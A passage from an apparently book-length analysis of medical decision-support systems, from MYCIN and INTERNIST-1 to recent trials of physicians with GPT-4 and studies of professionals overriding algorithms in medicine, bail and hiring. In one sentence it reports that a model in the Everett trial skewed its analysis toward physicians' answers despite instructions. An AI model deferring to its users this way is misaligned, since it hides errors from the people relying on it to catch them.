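INTERNIST-1, built at the University of Pittsburgh from the 1970s, was far more ambitious than either program. Its designers tried to capture the diagnostic expertise of Jack Myers, the university's chairman of medicine, across all of internal medicine. A typical consultation took 30 to 90 minutes.

Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, explain how their work on INTERNIST-1 led them to believe that the early designers' ambitious model of diagnostic support was partly to blame for doctors' lack of interest. In that model, the doctor gives the machine the facts of the case, answers its questions and waits for a verdict, as a visitor to Delphi waited for the oracle. Shortliffe, who had built MYCIN, a program of this kind, thought they were right. In *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, he summarises their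 two complaints, that the arrangement wasted doctors' special skill in observing patients and that it gave doctors too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to the case.

Quick Medical Reference (QMR) drew on the medical knowledge that the Pittsburgh team had collected for its predecessor, INTERNIST-1, but it let the doctor decide what to ask. She could look up the findings typical of a disease, or ask which diseases might explain two odd findings together, without submitting the whole case for a diagnosis. In giving doctors this control, QMR anticipated the displays that Sivaraman and colleagues later built for sepsis.

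Miller and Masarie gave an opinion based on experience, and their explanation is hard to separate from simpler ones. INTERNIST-1 was slow, and it also gave doctors little control over the consultation. A doctor who gave up after an hour of questions might have been happy with an oracle that answered in ten seconds.

### Which explanations fit?

Doctors did use some medical programs, including ONCOCIN, which the MYCIN team introduced at Stanford's cancer clinic in 1981. Doctors there already filled in a paper sheet at each chemotherapy visit. ONCOCIN put the sheet on a screen and usually had a treatment plan ready by the time the doctor had finished entering the data. The doctor could then accept or change the plan.

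The other program, PUFF, interpreted breathing tests at a San Francisco hospital from 1977. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2003), a textbook chapter, the commercial version sold to hundreds of sites. Laboratory programs of this type draft a report for a specialist to check, and the doctor who ordered the test never has to use the software.

| System | Task | Time it asked of the treating doctor | Use |
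|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Serious infections | Up to 30–60 minutes | Never routine |
| INTERNIST-1 | Internal medicine | 30–90 minutes | Research and teaching |
| Leeds program | Sudden abdominal pain | About 5 minutes | Trials and some hospitals, not widespread |
| ONCOCIN | Chemotherapy plans | 5–7 minutes, in place of a paper form | Limited, at one clinic |
| PUFF | Breathing tests | None | Hundreds of sites |

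The **data entry** explanation fits these cases best. The Leeds program and ONCOCIN took about the same number of minutes to use, but the time spent on ONCOCIN replaced work that the doctor had to do anyway. Hasman considered five minutes far too long for someone who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. Even in the 1986 trial, doctors ran the computer themselves in only 44.5% of the cases where they were supposed to get its advice, and a research assistant ran it for them in another 29.6%. ONCOCIN is weaker evidence than PUFF because it ran only at the clinic that had helped to design it.

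Doctors' willingness to spend five minutes on a consultation also depends on how much they expect it to help. Hasman describes a Dutch study in which trainee doctors treating fractures were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct. Doctors who feel that sure see little reason to consult a system. MYCIN's builders suspected the same about antibiotics. They had evidence that doctors often chose badly, but most doctors seemed satisfied with their choices.

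**Poor transfer between hospitals** was a problem for the Leeds program. In the invented example, suppose the program moves to a hospital where family doctors send in many more mild cases, so that only 10 patients in 100 have appendicitis. Now 6 patients with appendicitis and 9 without it report that the pain has moved, so the true chance is 40%, but a program that still uses the old figures gives 72%. Hasman adds that doctors in different places understood the same terms differently, which could make the advice dangerous, and that new sites needed training to use the program well. But poor transfer can't explain why Stanford's own doctors never used MYCIN.

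**Narrow scope** is less convincing as a general explanation. The Leeds program covered one complaint, and attempts to extend it to related conditions such as gynaecological disorders failed. Yet INTERNIST-1 had the broadest scope of all and stayed in research and teaching, while PUFF, which interpreted a single type of test, went into routine use. A narrow program is a nuisance when a busy doctor has to recognise which patients it is for and then go to a terminal, but not in a breathing laboratory, where every test that comes in is one the program can interpret.

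**Keeping the rules up to date** would have become a serious problem if MYCIN had entered use. Within five years of the end of active work, new antibiotics had made its advice out of date. Two of its medical experts were leaving Stanford, and funders were reluctant to pay for more rules once the program was large and competent. The team still had a working program in 1978 and could have tested it on a ward with little extra effort. They didn't because they expected doctors to find it too much trouble to use.

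**Legal fear** is harder to test, because MYCIN never reached the point where a patient could sue over its advice. The best evidence comes from *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, in which Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate how likely various effects of computer consultation were, from −2 (likely) to +2 (unlikely). Serious legal and ethical problems scored 0.32, so on average the physicians thought them slightly unlikely. They did expect patients to blame the computer for mistakes in treatment.

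The same survey gives little support to **professional resistance** as an explanation. The physicians thought it unlikely that computers would reduce the need for specialists (0.99), and they did not insist that a program never make a wrong diagnosis. They most wanted a program to explain its advice. MYCIN could already do this, so explaining advice was not enough to get a program used. However, more than half of the sample had signed up for a course on medical computing, and only 41% of the other physicians contacted returned the questionnaire, so hostile doctors may well be underrepresented.

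Adams and colleagues surveyed people who had used a system at work. Of the 76 users who replied, four disapproved on principle, while 23 (30.3%) complained that it took too long when they were busy. Almost all respondents thought it should be more widely available. Users in a trial may be unusually willing to use one, but their complaints were mostly about time.

### XCON, an expert system at work

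Outside medicine, at least one expert system of the same period was in heavy use. Digital Equipment Corporation, an American manufacturer, assembled computers to order from a long list of parts. A salesperson might forget a cable, or order more circuit boards than the cabinet could hold, and technicians had to find such mistakes by hand. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program, later called XCON, to do this work, and Digital began using it in 1980. XCON read the customer's order, added missing parts and worked out where each component should go. It eventually processed tens of thousands of orders.

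Like MYCIN, XCON used if-then rules, but it worked forwards from the data. It could do so because the order already listed what the customer wanted, so nobody had to answer a series of questions. The rules were also firmer, because a board either fits in a slot or doesn't, and Digital's own engineers had designed both. If XCON made a mistake, somebody was likely to notice when the machine was assembled and could correct the rule, whereas a doctor who gives the wrong antibiotic may never learn whether the patient would have recovered on another one. Configuring a computer was close to what Gorry and Morton called a structured problem.

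The incentives also differed. Digital paid for XCON, kept the savings from faster, more accurate orders, and could tell its staff to use the program. The Leeds program mainly benefited patients and the health service, but it took five minutes of a junior doctor's time on a busy night.

XCON is also the best evidence that upkeep alone does not explain why the medical systems failed to take over. Judith Bachant, who worked on XCON at Digital, and two colleagues reported in 1987 that it had grown to 6,200 rules and about half changed every year. Digital kept paying for the revisions because new products made them necessary and the company depended on the system.

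Prescribing software comes closest to this arrangement in medicine. The doctor has to enter the drug order anyway, and the program can check it against the patient's record if the two are linked. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* notes that doctors usually welcome such software because it supports a task they already do and often prints the prescription. By 2003 it was widely used, and it did roughly what the Stanford team had wanted before they settled for a program that doctors consulted at a terminal.

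## Does a professional with a system do better than either alone?

Prescribing software spread because it fitted work that doctors already did, but wide use doesn't show that it improved their decisions. Once researchers have scored the professional, the system and the two together on the same cases, they can calculate both augmentation and complementarity:

augmentation = team's score − professional's score

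complementarity = team's score − the better of the two solo scores

If complementarity is positive, accuracy alone is a reason to keep both.

### The arithmetic of a team

Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic system each give a diagnosis for the same 100 patients, with these invented results.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 65 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 20 | 5 |

Alone, the doctor scores 75 and the system 85. If the doctor sees both answers and must choose one of them, the most the team can score is 95, because neither has the right answer for the last five patients. The outcome depends on the 30 patients for whom exactly one of the two is right:

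team's score = 65 + split cases in which the doctor picks the right answer

To beat the system's 85, she has to pick correctly in more than 20 of the 30. If she tosses a coin each time, she can expect to get 15 right, and the team scores 80, compared with her 75 alone and the system's 85. She can match the system by always adopting its answer, but then she contributes nothing.

So she has to reject the system's answer sometimes and, like the expert who reverses a formula's predictions, be right more often than wrong when she does. If she keeps her own answer for 12 of the 30 patients, and her answer is right for eight while the system's is right for the other four, the team scores 85 + 8 − 4 = 89.

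The ceiling depends on how many patients both the doctor and the system get wrong. Suppose the doctor still scored 75 and the system 85, but she was right only about patients whom the system also got right. The ceiling would then be 85, and even perfect choices between their answers could not produce complementarity. A real team can occasionally exceed its ceiling, because a wrong suggestion may remind the doctor of a third diagnosis, which is correct.

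### Friedman's "fundamental theorem"

In 2009 Charles Friedman, an American specialist in medical informatics, proposed a "fundamental theorem" for his field, which holds that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person without it. He meant it as a statement of what the field should aim for, not as a result proved from axioms. He added that the resource has to offer something the person doesn't already know, and that the result depends on how the two interact, so nobody can predict it by studying either one separately.

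The theorem is only about augmentation. The doctor who tosses a coin satisfies it with her score of 80, although the system would have scored 85 without her, because augmentation requires only that she do better with the system than she would alone.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* also argues that current systems should be judged by whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, partly because regulators require human oversight. That is the right test for a hospital that will keep the physician in the decision whatever the results, but it doesn't show whether a physician using the software does better than the software alone.

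### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, covered tasks as different as classifying images and writing code. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or paid online workers.

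To compare such different tasks, the researchers expressed each gain or loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, teams showed augmentation, beating people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain. They did not show complementarity, because they fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever partner was better alone.

That average combines opposite results. Teams beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when it was better. Vaccaro and her colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others, who used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People were right about 81% of bird photographs alone and 90% with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to copy the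 AI's answers.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The starting point probably matters too, since people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. A person who keeps her own answer unless persuaded to change it starts level with the benchmark, the better of the two working alone, only if she is the stronger partner. If the system is stronger, she starts below it.

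Teams of a person and an AI did worst at choosing among fixed options, where they scored 0.27 below the better of the two working alone. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 above, though chance could explain this. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had reached its answer, made no measurable difference. In nearly all the experiments on decisions, the person and the AI each did the whole task. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, too few to show whether that helps.

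The results varied widely from one experiment to another, and the search for studies ended about three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The synthesis is therefore better evidence about how people use advice that may be wrong than about how well doctors do with a current language model.

### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the poor results are partly due to how the experiments were designed. They reviewed the 74 papers in Vaccaro's synthesis and recorded how each experiment was run. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance to discover which cases the AI handled badly.

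Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after each case. Teams averaged 0.12 above the better partner with this feedback and 0.17 below without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the researchers describe the evidence for a difference between them as tentative.

The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Teams that received explanations without feedback fell 0.31 short of the better partner, while those that received both were 0.30 ahead. This makes sense if people need to see outcomes before they can tell a good explanation from one that is only plausible. But only 24 of the 370 results came from teams with both, and no experiment assigned feedback at random, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways.

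Even if Berger and colleagues are right, many doctors work in conditions like those of the participants who received no feedback. A doctor who sends a patient home may never hear whether her diagnosis was correct. Berger and colleagues note that people learn less from late or unreliable feedback. Their findings are most encouraging for work in which professionals soon learn how their decisions turned out.

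### Reviews of clinical studies

Reviews confined to medicine have reached similar conclusions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 studies from clinical settings and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician using AI rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, as one would expect if juniors make more mistakes that a system can correct. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the system's output together than when they had to commit to a judgement first.

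The evidence on language models is much thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies published by late June 2025 that compared clinicians with and without a language model. In the two that measured combined scores for diagnosis and management, scores rose by 4.9 percentage points with a model, but the researchers calculated that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Clinicians' notes improved, but factual errors remained common, at about 26% to 36%. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using it did not always outperform it.

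Counting favourable studies gives a more positive picture. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most reported benefits for human–AI teams, but most measured short-term performance on a task and few followed patients.

A system can save professionals time even if it does not make them more accurate. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study by Guido and colleagues in which staff screened cancer patients for clinical trials. Staff working with AI were about as accurate as staff who read the charts unaided, but took much less time. Both formulas at the start of this section would show no gain from the AI.

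### Letting a formula combine the answers

In most of these studies, a person sees the system's advice and then decides. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) instead used a formula to combine independent diagnoses from people and language models. The study used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses, and five models supplied lists for the same cases.

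A diagnosis earns one point for first place on a list, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. The formula multiplies these points by a weight that reflects how accurate the list's source has been on other cases. Suppose the weights are equal. A doctor lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second, while a model lists pneumonia first, heart failure second and the clot third. Pneumonia wins by 1.5 points to 1.33. If a second model lists the clot first and pneumonia third, the clot wins by 2.33 to 1.83.

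Groups that combined physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, individual models, or groups of only physicians or only models. Adding a single physician could improve even a model that outperformed most physicians, because the two made different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician had listed the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of those cases.

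This is the clearest evidence in medicine that professionals and systems complement each other, but the physician no longer makes the final choice. Her opinion is an input to the formula that determines the diagnosis. Dawes recommended a similar division of labour for simple formulas, in which experts supply the knowledge and arithmetic is used to combine it. In a hospital that adopted the method, physicians would improve the diagnoses without having authority over any of them.

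The five models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large, all at least two and a half years old by October 2026. A newer model that missed fewer diagnoses would leave physicians less to add, unless the cases it still missed were easy for physicians. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* notes that the study used written cases instead of patients and did not cover treatment.

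### Physicians with GPT-4

A professional might improve little with a system's help, even when the system alone does much better. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases and let half of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had written, scored 92%.

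Perhaps they didn't know how to use it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this with the same cases and a customised GPT-4. The 70 physicians pasted each case into the program, which gave its own diagnoses and could then compare its views with the physician's and comment on both. One group saw the AI's opinion first, while the other answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites before consulting the AI.

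Physicians scored 85% when they consulted the AI before giving their own answers and 82% when they consulted it afterwards. The comparison score of 75%, for physicians with ordinary resources, came from the second group's answers before they saw the AI, so part of that group's gain might come from looking at the case again. Still, after they consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

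The overall difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did 8.9 percentage points better, which fits Liu's finding that clinicians gain more from seeing the case and the advice together.

The trial does not show that physicians working with the AI do better than the AI alone. Everett and colleagues give the score of the AI alone as 90% in their abstract and 87% in their results, both higher than either group's score. They found no statistically significant difference between the AI and the teams, but they scored only 30 of the AI's answers, so they could easily have missed a real difference. The trial does suggest that a better arrangement can recover much of the accuracy that physicians in Goh's trial left unused.

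In the second-opinion group, the researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. In the transcripts, however, its analysis seemed to lean towards those answers, which would make it less likely to catch the physician's mistakes.

OpenAI released the original GPT-4 in March 2023, so the technology in both trials was more than three and a half years old by October 2026. The newer model o1-preview later scored 97% on the six cases that Goh's physicians saw.

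Other researchers have used live simulations instead of written cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in an estimated 62.3% of consultations without the copilot and 74.6% with it. This is a substantial improvement, though the consultations were still simulated.

### Kenya: better notes, similar outcomes

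Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, tested a language model on real patients. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and are not physicians, provide most of the network's care. The tool, AI Consult, checks the patient's record in the background as the officer fills it in. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red one opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

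*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without an AI decision-support tool. Physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these officers' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

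*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. A panel of experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

Those raw figures slightly favour working without the tool, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. The mix of clinics differed greatly between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the control group. If treatment fails more often at such a clinic regardless of who provides it, the raw comparison is biased against the tool. The adjusted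 estimate is uncertain, and is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Reviewers of 2,000 records more often rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate when officers had the tool. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in whether patients received the correct antibiotics or in how officers managed high blood pressure. The tool may have improved officers' written records more than the care they gave. Treatment may also have improved by too little to detect. The failure rate was only 2%, so even a perfect tool could have prevented at most 20 failures per 1,000 patients.

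Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red warnings. The experts judged 92% of the advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. Much of the tool's potential benefit may have been lost because officers often did not follow its advice fully. The trial had no group treated by the software alone, so it could not test whether officers and software together do better than either alone.

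Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024. The trial report specifies a version released in May 2025, although enrolment began in April 2025. The model was at least 17 months old by October 2026.

### Nigeria: does the judge need to see the patient?

The Kenyan ratings came from people reading records, and a record shows only what the clinician wrote down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, designed a study at two Nigerian clinics to avoid this limitation. A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

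The health workers said the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians who had examined the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The advice led the health workers to add 24 anaemia tests for patients with a known result, and only one was positive.

For 59 patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the written notes. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the share was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised ones. The physicians who had met the patients found a drop of only about 4 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers chose these patients mainly because their plans looked harmful or had changed a lot, so the figures don't describe typical patients, but both groups of physicians rated the same plans.

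It isn't certain which judges were right. Much of the disagreement was about patients with high blood pressure. The academic physicians had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians on site may have known that a patient would not benefit from more aggressive treatment. At the least, the study is a reason to be cautious about claims of better care based only on better records.

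Abaluck and colleagues also measured how well people pick out good advice, which determines how well a team does when the professional and the system disagree. They used GPT-5 to classify the model's recommendations, which averaged nearly four per patient. About 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Among the recommendations that health workers followed, the share was 58%, so they chose only slightly better than chance. Fully trained physicians might choose better. The clinics gathered these data between January and May 2025, so the model was at least 16 months old by October 2026.

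| Trial | Model giving advice | Person alone | Person with system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% score | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% score | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% or 90% |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2.0% treatment failure | 2.2% | Not tested |
| Abaluck and colleagues | In use by early 2025 | 64% of plans with an error | 63% | Not tested |

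### Weather forecasters and better guidance

Weather forecasting shows how a professional's contribution changes as the guidance improves over decades, whereas all these trials measure it at a single point in time. A computer model simulates the atmosphere, statistical formulas correct its output using its past errors, and a forecaster decides whether to change the result. Meteorologists keep both the guidance and the final forecast and can compare them with the weather a day or a few days later. Forecasters therefore get the prompt feedback that most of Vaccaro's participants lacked.

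In 2014, David Novak and colleagues examined how much forecasters at the American government's Weather Prediction Center improved on computer forecasts. Over about two decades, the forecasters improved on the two main American models by 20% to 40% when predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day. They improved on the leading European model by 5% to 15%. When forecasting temperatures several days ahead, they improved on the computer guidance most when they made large changes to it.

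So forecasters kept improving on the computer models even as the models got better. But Novak and colleagues also compared the forecasters with the best guidance available at about the same time, which combined many simulations and corrected them for known errors. The forecasters did not beat it on rain or maximum temperature.

An earlier study by Jeff Baars and Clifford Mass similarly found that averaging the corrected output of several models generally predicted temperature and rain at least as well as American forecasters did. The forecasters did better mainly at short range and when temperatures were far from normal.

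How much a professional appears to add therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. Forecasters looked indispensable when compared with raw model output, but much less so once statisticians had corrected the model's predictable errors. Similarly, a doctor may add a lot to a poorly adapted system but little after someone has adjusted it to the hospital's patients. The forecasting records predate the machine-learned weather models of the 2020s, so they can't show how much forecasters add to current guidance.

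### Should physicians step aside for some tasks?

If systems keep improving and physicians don't, physicians will increasingly make the combined result worse. In the earlier example, the doctor scores 75 alone and the system scores 85. If an upgrade raises the system's score to 95, both are right for 73 patients, only the doctor for 2, only the system for 22, and neither for 3. Together they can score at most 97, two points more than the system alone. If the doctor rejects the system's answer in five of the cases where only one of them is right, and these include both cases where she is right, she corrects two errors but introduces three. The team then scores 94, one point less than the system alone.

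If software diagnoses more accurately alone than with a physician, a hospital that wanted the most accurate diagnoses would stop asking the physician to approve each one and would use her time elsewhere. Vaccaro's finding that people make a stronger AI perform worse supports this argument, as do Goh's results with physicians. The argument applies to particular tasks and doesn't require replacing physicians altogether. In 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, who both work on medical AI, suggested in the *New York Times* that software could handle some routine cases alone while doctors concentrated on harder ones.

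*Beyond autonomy*, a 2026 article in a radiology journal, argues that medicine needs AI teammates and should give up on fully autonomous AI doctors. It cites a Stanford study in which combining the best individual AI agents reduced diagnostic accuracy from 77.4% to 67.7%. This suggests that strong parts can make a weak system, but it is equally a reason not to assume that a strong physician and a strong program will make a good team.

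A better reply is that how much physicians lower a system's performance depends on how the two are combined. Everett's physicians came much closer to the AI's score than Goh's did, with the same cases and an adviser from the same family of models. Berger's analysis suggests that feedback might help further, although nobody has yet shown this in a controlled experiment with doctors. Including physicians' opinions improved the results of Zöller's formula, under which physicians could not reject a correct answer. These results weaken the case for ignoring physicians, but Zöller's doesn't support giving them the final say.

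The system's score when working alone can also mislead, because it often depends on information that a clinician has collected. In the Nigerian study, when researchers replaced the patient descriptions in the health workers' plans with the physicians' descriptions, the model's recommendations about laboratory tests moved closer to the physicians' decisions. Removing the person who approves the diagnosis is therefore a much smaller step than removing the person who examines the patient, and the experiments on written cases provide evidence only about removing the approver.

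Accuracy scores also weight every mistake equally. If the two errors the doctor corrects in the upgraded system would have been fatal and the three she adds are trivial, patients are better off with the team, which scores 94, than with the system alone, which scores 95. This could be reason enough to keep a doctor, if she does catch the dangerous errors. A trial could show whether she does only if it counted those errors separately.

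The argument for removing the physician is strongest where the system is clearly more accurate on the same kind of patient, the input contains nearly everything relevant, and errors are noticed soon enough to correct. Reading a standard test may meet these conditions, but deciding what to do for a patient with several illnesses probably doesn't, since much of the relevant information may be missing from the record. MIRA's successor was almost always right about appendicitis but missed most cases of bleeding around the brain, so a hospital that let it work alone would first need a reliable way to tell which patients to use it for.

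## When professionals overrule the system, are they right?

An override is a professional's decision to depart from a system's recommendation. A doctor who works with an accurate system improves on it only if she overrides it in the right cases. She may wrongly follow the gentamicin warning, lowering the dose even though she has just learned that the blood sample came from another patient. Or she may wrongly override it, closing the warning out of habit when the patient's kidneys are failing.

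### Two opposite errors

Automation bias, or following a system when other evidence shows it is wrong, can lead to two kinds of error. A doctor makes an error of commission if she follows the software's advice to lower a dose when that advice is based on another patient's blood test. She makes an error of omission if the software shows no warning, perhaps because a laboratory result has not arrived, and she assumes the dose is safe. The standard example of omission is pilots in highly automated cockpits, who tend to rely on automated cues and stop looking for other information.

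Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises research on why people rely on systems too much or too little. Complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on a system too much, while being accountable for the decision makes them rely on it less. People lose faith in a system when they see it repeat a mistake. They also resist it when they have no control over its output, and some will knowingly give up accuracy for a little control.

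De-Arteaga and colleagues also notice that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and fault-finding, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best forecaster is often wrong. This might mean that radiologists are more likely to accept bad advice and bail judges to reject good advice, or it may only reflect which tasks researchers chose to study. The Kenyan clinical officers were treating illness, yet they fully followed only a fifth of the red warnings, even though experts had judged most of the warnings sound.

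### The arithmetic of overrides

A professional who overrides yes-or-no recommendations improves the results only if she is right in more than half of her overrides, as was the case for the expert who reversed a formula's predictions.

Suppose a system is right in 85 of 100 cases and a professional overrides 12 of its recommendations. If seven of those 12 were wrong, she gains seven right answers and loses five, for a total of 87. If only five were wrong, the total falls to 83.

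Overriding gets harder to justify as the system improves. Once it is right 95% of the time, a professional who still overrides 12 of every 100 recommendations makes the result worse even if she catches all five errors, because she also reverses seven right answers.

If all mistakes are equally bad, overriding a recommendation is worthwhile when it is wrong more than half the time. But suppose a child-protection office thinks that missing a child in danger is nine times as bad as investigating a family needlessly. Overriding "do not investigate" is then worthwhile if that recommendation is wrong more than one time in ten, while overriding "investigate" is worthwhile only if it is wrong more than nine times in ten.

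The share of overrides that must be right for overriding to improve results also changes when there are more than two possible answers, as in diagnosis. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. But if the system is right in two of the ten cases she overrides and she is right in three, her overrides improve the results even though seven of them are wrong.

### Bail judges and hiring managers

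The simulation of New York bail decisions did not show what happens when judges see an algorithm's recommendation and are free to ignore it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this in a large mid-Atlantic city, where 62 judges decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system based on factors such as age and criminal record recommended detention for about 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

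A judge may override a recommendation because she thinks the court should jail fewer people. The researchers separated this preference from her skill at prediction by comparing her with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 defendants out of 100, they estimated how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. As in New York, nobody knew what any of those 80 whom she had jailed would have done if released. But cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could extrapolate from the judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

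The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges overrode it no better than chance.

These better judges were hard to pick out. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, did so for similar-looking defendants, and had similar politics and years of experience, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. The other judges did worse than the model of themselves, while the better judges did better, so their departures from it reflected something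 real about the defendants.

In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Judges in this city generally decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the better judges probably weren't better because they were good at reading people in court. The report mentioned some things that the algorithm ignored, such as signs of mental illness or a threat to a witness. Overrides might be better, or worse, in a court where judges spend longer with defendants.

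The estimates depend heavily on the random assignment of cases. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, so judges caring more about one than the other probably does not explain them.

Employers face a similar choice about how much freedom to give their managers. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. Turnover was a serious problem for these firms, since half of the workers whose jobs had ended had lasted no more than 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training.

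The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better colour rating. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Workers hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's exception rate was associated with 6% to 7% less time in the job.

The data did not record job offers, so the researchers could not tell whether a manager had hired a yellow applicant only because every green one had turned the job down. They therefore also looked at green and yellow applicants whom a manager had passed over for a red one but who started work there in a later month. The greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and the yellows about 12% longer. In the firms that measured output, the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays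 in exchange for more productive workers.

Hoffman and colleagues did not randomly vary how much freedom managers had, so their evidence on this point is weaker than the bail study's. But both studies suggest that most people who override a fairly simple prediction about human behaviour make it worse.

### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

Call workers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where they answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that searches public records on the family and shows a risk score from 1 to 20. If it scores the risk that a child will be removed from home at 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

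The county later discovered that a software fault had fed wrong values into some of the scores, often by recording a zero where the family did have a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores, compared them with those the workers had seen, and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later version of the study, reports that workers overrode the tool appropriately in most of these cases, and in particular still sent investigators when the score was too low. Workers showed a slight automation bias when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool.

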